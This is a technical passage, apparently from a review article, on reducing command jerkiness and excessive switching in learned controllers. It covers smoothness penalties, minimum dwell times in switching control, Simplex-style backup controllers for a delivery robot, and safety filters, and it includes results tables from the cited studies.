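| Penalty | Runner: reward | Runner: jerkiness | Lander: reward | Lander: jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,052 | 6.81 | 204 | 2.52 |
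| First difference | 990 | 2.81 | 102 | 2.22 |
| Second difference | 937 | 1.73 | 185 | 1.50 |
| Third difference | 725 | 1.44 | 230 | 1.05 |

The third penalty gives the smoothest commands in both tasks, but it reduces the runner's reward by 31%. The lander's rewards varied too much between runs to show a real gain. The comparison also favours the third penalty for two reasons. Ahmed and colleagues used the same constant for all three penalties, which makes the third much heavier for an oscillating command, and they measured smoothness by the same quantity that the third penalises.

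In a simulated two-zone building, the smoother controller switched heating and cooling equipment 60% less often. Ahmed and colleagues measured the controller's behavior but did not prove anything about its safety. A proof would have to include the last three commands in the state. Because these commands are continuous, the analysis could store them only as ranges, and dividing each command into 20 ranges would give 8,000 possible histories.

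*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty on successive commands limits the expected difference between the commands in any two states that lead to the same next state. The limit applies only to the average difference, so the network could still make a rare large jump, which a reachability analysis would have to allow for. The method raises the penalty gradually so that the network learns the task before it learns to be smooth. It reduced oscillation in simulation and on real hardware without hurting performance. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) includes a penalty on the second difference, and again the evidence comes from benchmark tests.

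An online penalty on continuous commands is harder to verify than one on a list of scores, because the controller has to search for the best command while it runs. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) developed a reachability analysis for such controllers in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*. Their controllers start from a command of zero and improve it in a few steps, each following the slope of a cost function. The analysis treats every step as part of the system's motion, alongside the physical movement.

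They used it to verify that a simplified quadrotor and a cart balancing a pole settle near their targets from a range of starting states. The calculations are demanding. For the cart, the slope with respect to one command is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator.

The cost function in these examples depends on the size of the commands, not on how much they change. Because every search starts from zero, the controller carries no information from one decision to the next. Penalizing changes would require including the last command in the state, much as VerticalCAS includes the previous advisory.

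### Minimum times between switches

A timer did not look promising for VerticalCAS, because it still allows one reversal after another. It works better when every available decision, if held long enough, brings the system back to normal. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, study a program that chooses among several controllers, each of which is stable on its own. Stable here means that the distance from the resting state, ‖*x<sub>t</sub>*‖, satisfies:

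$$\|x_t\| \le \kappa\,\rho^t\,\|x_0\| + \beta W$$

*W* is the largest possible disturbance. The factor ρ is below 1 and makes the initial distance fade, but κ may be well above 1, so the distance can grow before it shrinks. A program that switches too soon may use each controller only while the distance is still growing.

This happens with two of the four controllers in their example. Without disturbances, either one alone brings the system to rest. But if the program alternates between them at every step, the state can grow by about 18% every two steps, as shown by multiplying the matrices that describe one step under each.

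The remedy is to keep each controller for at least τ steps, with τ large enough that κρ<sup>τ</sup> is below 1. In the example κ is 5.2 and ρ is 0.78. After six steps κρ<sup>τ</sup> is 1.17, and after seven it is 0.91, so the minimum is seven steps. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the distance then never exceeds a fixed limit. With *q* short for κρ<sup>τ</sup>, the limit is:

$$\beta W + \kappa\left(\frac{\beta W}{1-q} + \|x_0\|\right)$$

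The proof holds whatever the selecting program proposes, so a neural network could do the selecting without needing to be verified. The time since the last switch replaces the reversal count. In this example, there are only 28 possible combinations of that time and the current controller.

A fixed limit can still be far too large to be useful. For a system that starts from rest with disturbances of at most 0.2, the formula guarantees a distance below 289, compared with 4.7 for a single controller. Doubling the minimum time between switches to 14 steps lowers the limit to 34. To rule out a particular dangerous state, a designer would probably still need a reachability analysis that includes the timer in the state.

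In their simulations, Nakamura and colleagues chose costs that favor frequent switching. Without the timer, the state moved much further from rest. All four controllers were linear formulas, and the proof assumes that the program has an accurate model of how the system moves.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) drops that last assumption for linear systems. Its algorithm learns the dynamics from data and uses a learned controller only when the data are good enough to certify it, otherwise falling back on a controller known to be stable. It calculates a separate minimum time for each switch, based on the controllers before and after it. The certificate can be trusted only if the range of dynamics the algorithm considers plausible includes the true dynamics.

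### Alternating between a learned controller and its backup

A safety mechanism can itself introduce switching. In the *Simplex architecture*, a learned controller runs the system until the system is about to leave the region from which a simpler backup controller can recover. The backup then takes over and later returns control. If it does so too early, the learned controller may steer the system straight back to the boundary. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists rules for returning control without excessive switching among the requirements for such a design.

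Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used a timer for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Once the backup controller took over, the timer kept it in control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery they had seen. They found this time and the recovery region by running 1.19 million simulations, which measured the robot's safety without proving it.

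In further simulations, a badly trained controller strayed up to 2.75 metres on a square track, and the backup reduced this to 0.94 metres. That was within the limit but well above the 0.68 metres expected from the earlier simulations, because the track had sharper turns. A well-trained controller strayed up to 1.38 metres alone and 0.71 metres with the backup, but the backup also reduced its average speed from 0.73 to 0.49 metres per second.

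A year later, some of the same researchers replaced the timer with a condition on the robot's state in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026). They calculate the recovery region by reachability analysis, and the backup returns control once the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path. The gap between the two boundaries creates hysteresis, and the memory only has to record which controller is active and which backup can take over.

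The design has two backups. While recovering, the robot may switch only to a backup with a shorter guaranteed recovery time. This limits the number of switches between backups, but not the number of times the learned controller can trigger a new recovery. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, recovery took about 2.5 seconds on average, and the robot stayed within 1 metre.

The decision module predicts where the robot will be after a short time and checks whether a backup controller could recover from there. According to the proof, looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead is enough. The table adds up the results with both backups on three circular tracks, where the researchers deliberately introduced steering faults.

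| Prediction time | Backup interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 12 | 8 | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 16 | 9 | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 43 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 24 | 0 | 0.58 m |

The equations in the proof leave out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The longer prediction time made up for this, but the researchers found it by trial and error, so the proof does not cover the robot as it was driven. With a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, a neural network then drove an urban route three times. The backup controller took over about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. Varying the hysteresis in simulation made no consistent difference.

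Another way to avoid abrupt switching is to correct the learned controller's command as little as possible. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that switching to a purely safe policy made a robot jitter. Its filter instead samples up to 200 commands and, from those with an acceptable learned safety score, picks the one closest to the original. The method uses no count or timer, and it has no safety proof because the score is itself learned.

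The problem remains, even with small corrections, if the controller keeps pushing against the filter. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026), a humanoid robot tries to follow a movement that would take its hand into a forbidden area. The filter holds the hand back, the controller reaches forward again to correct the hand's position, and the robot shakes. Training with the filter on is not enough, because an extreme command and a moderate one can lead to the same filtered movement and earn the same reward. The paper recommends that any penalty on changes compare the new command with the last filtered command the robot carried out, much as the reversal rule in VerticalCAS has to use the advisory actually issued.
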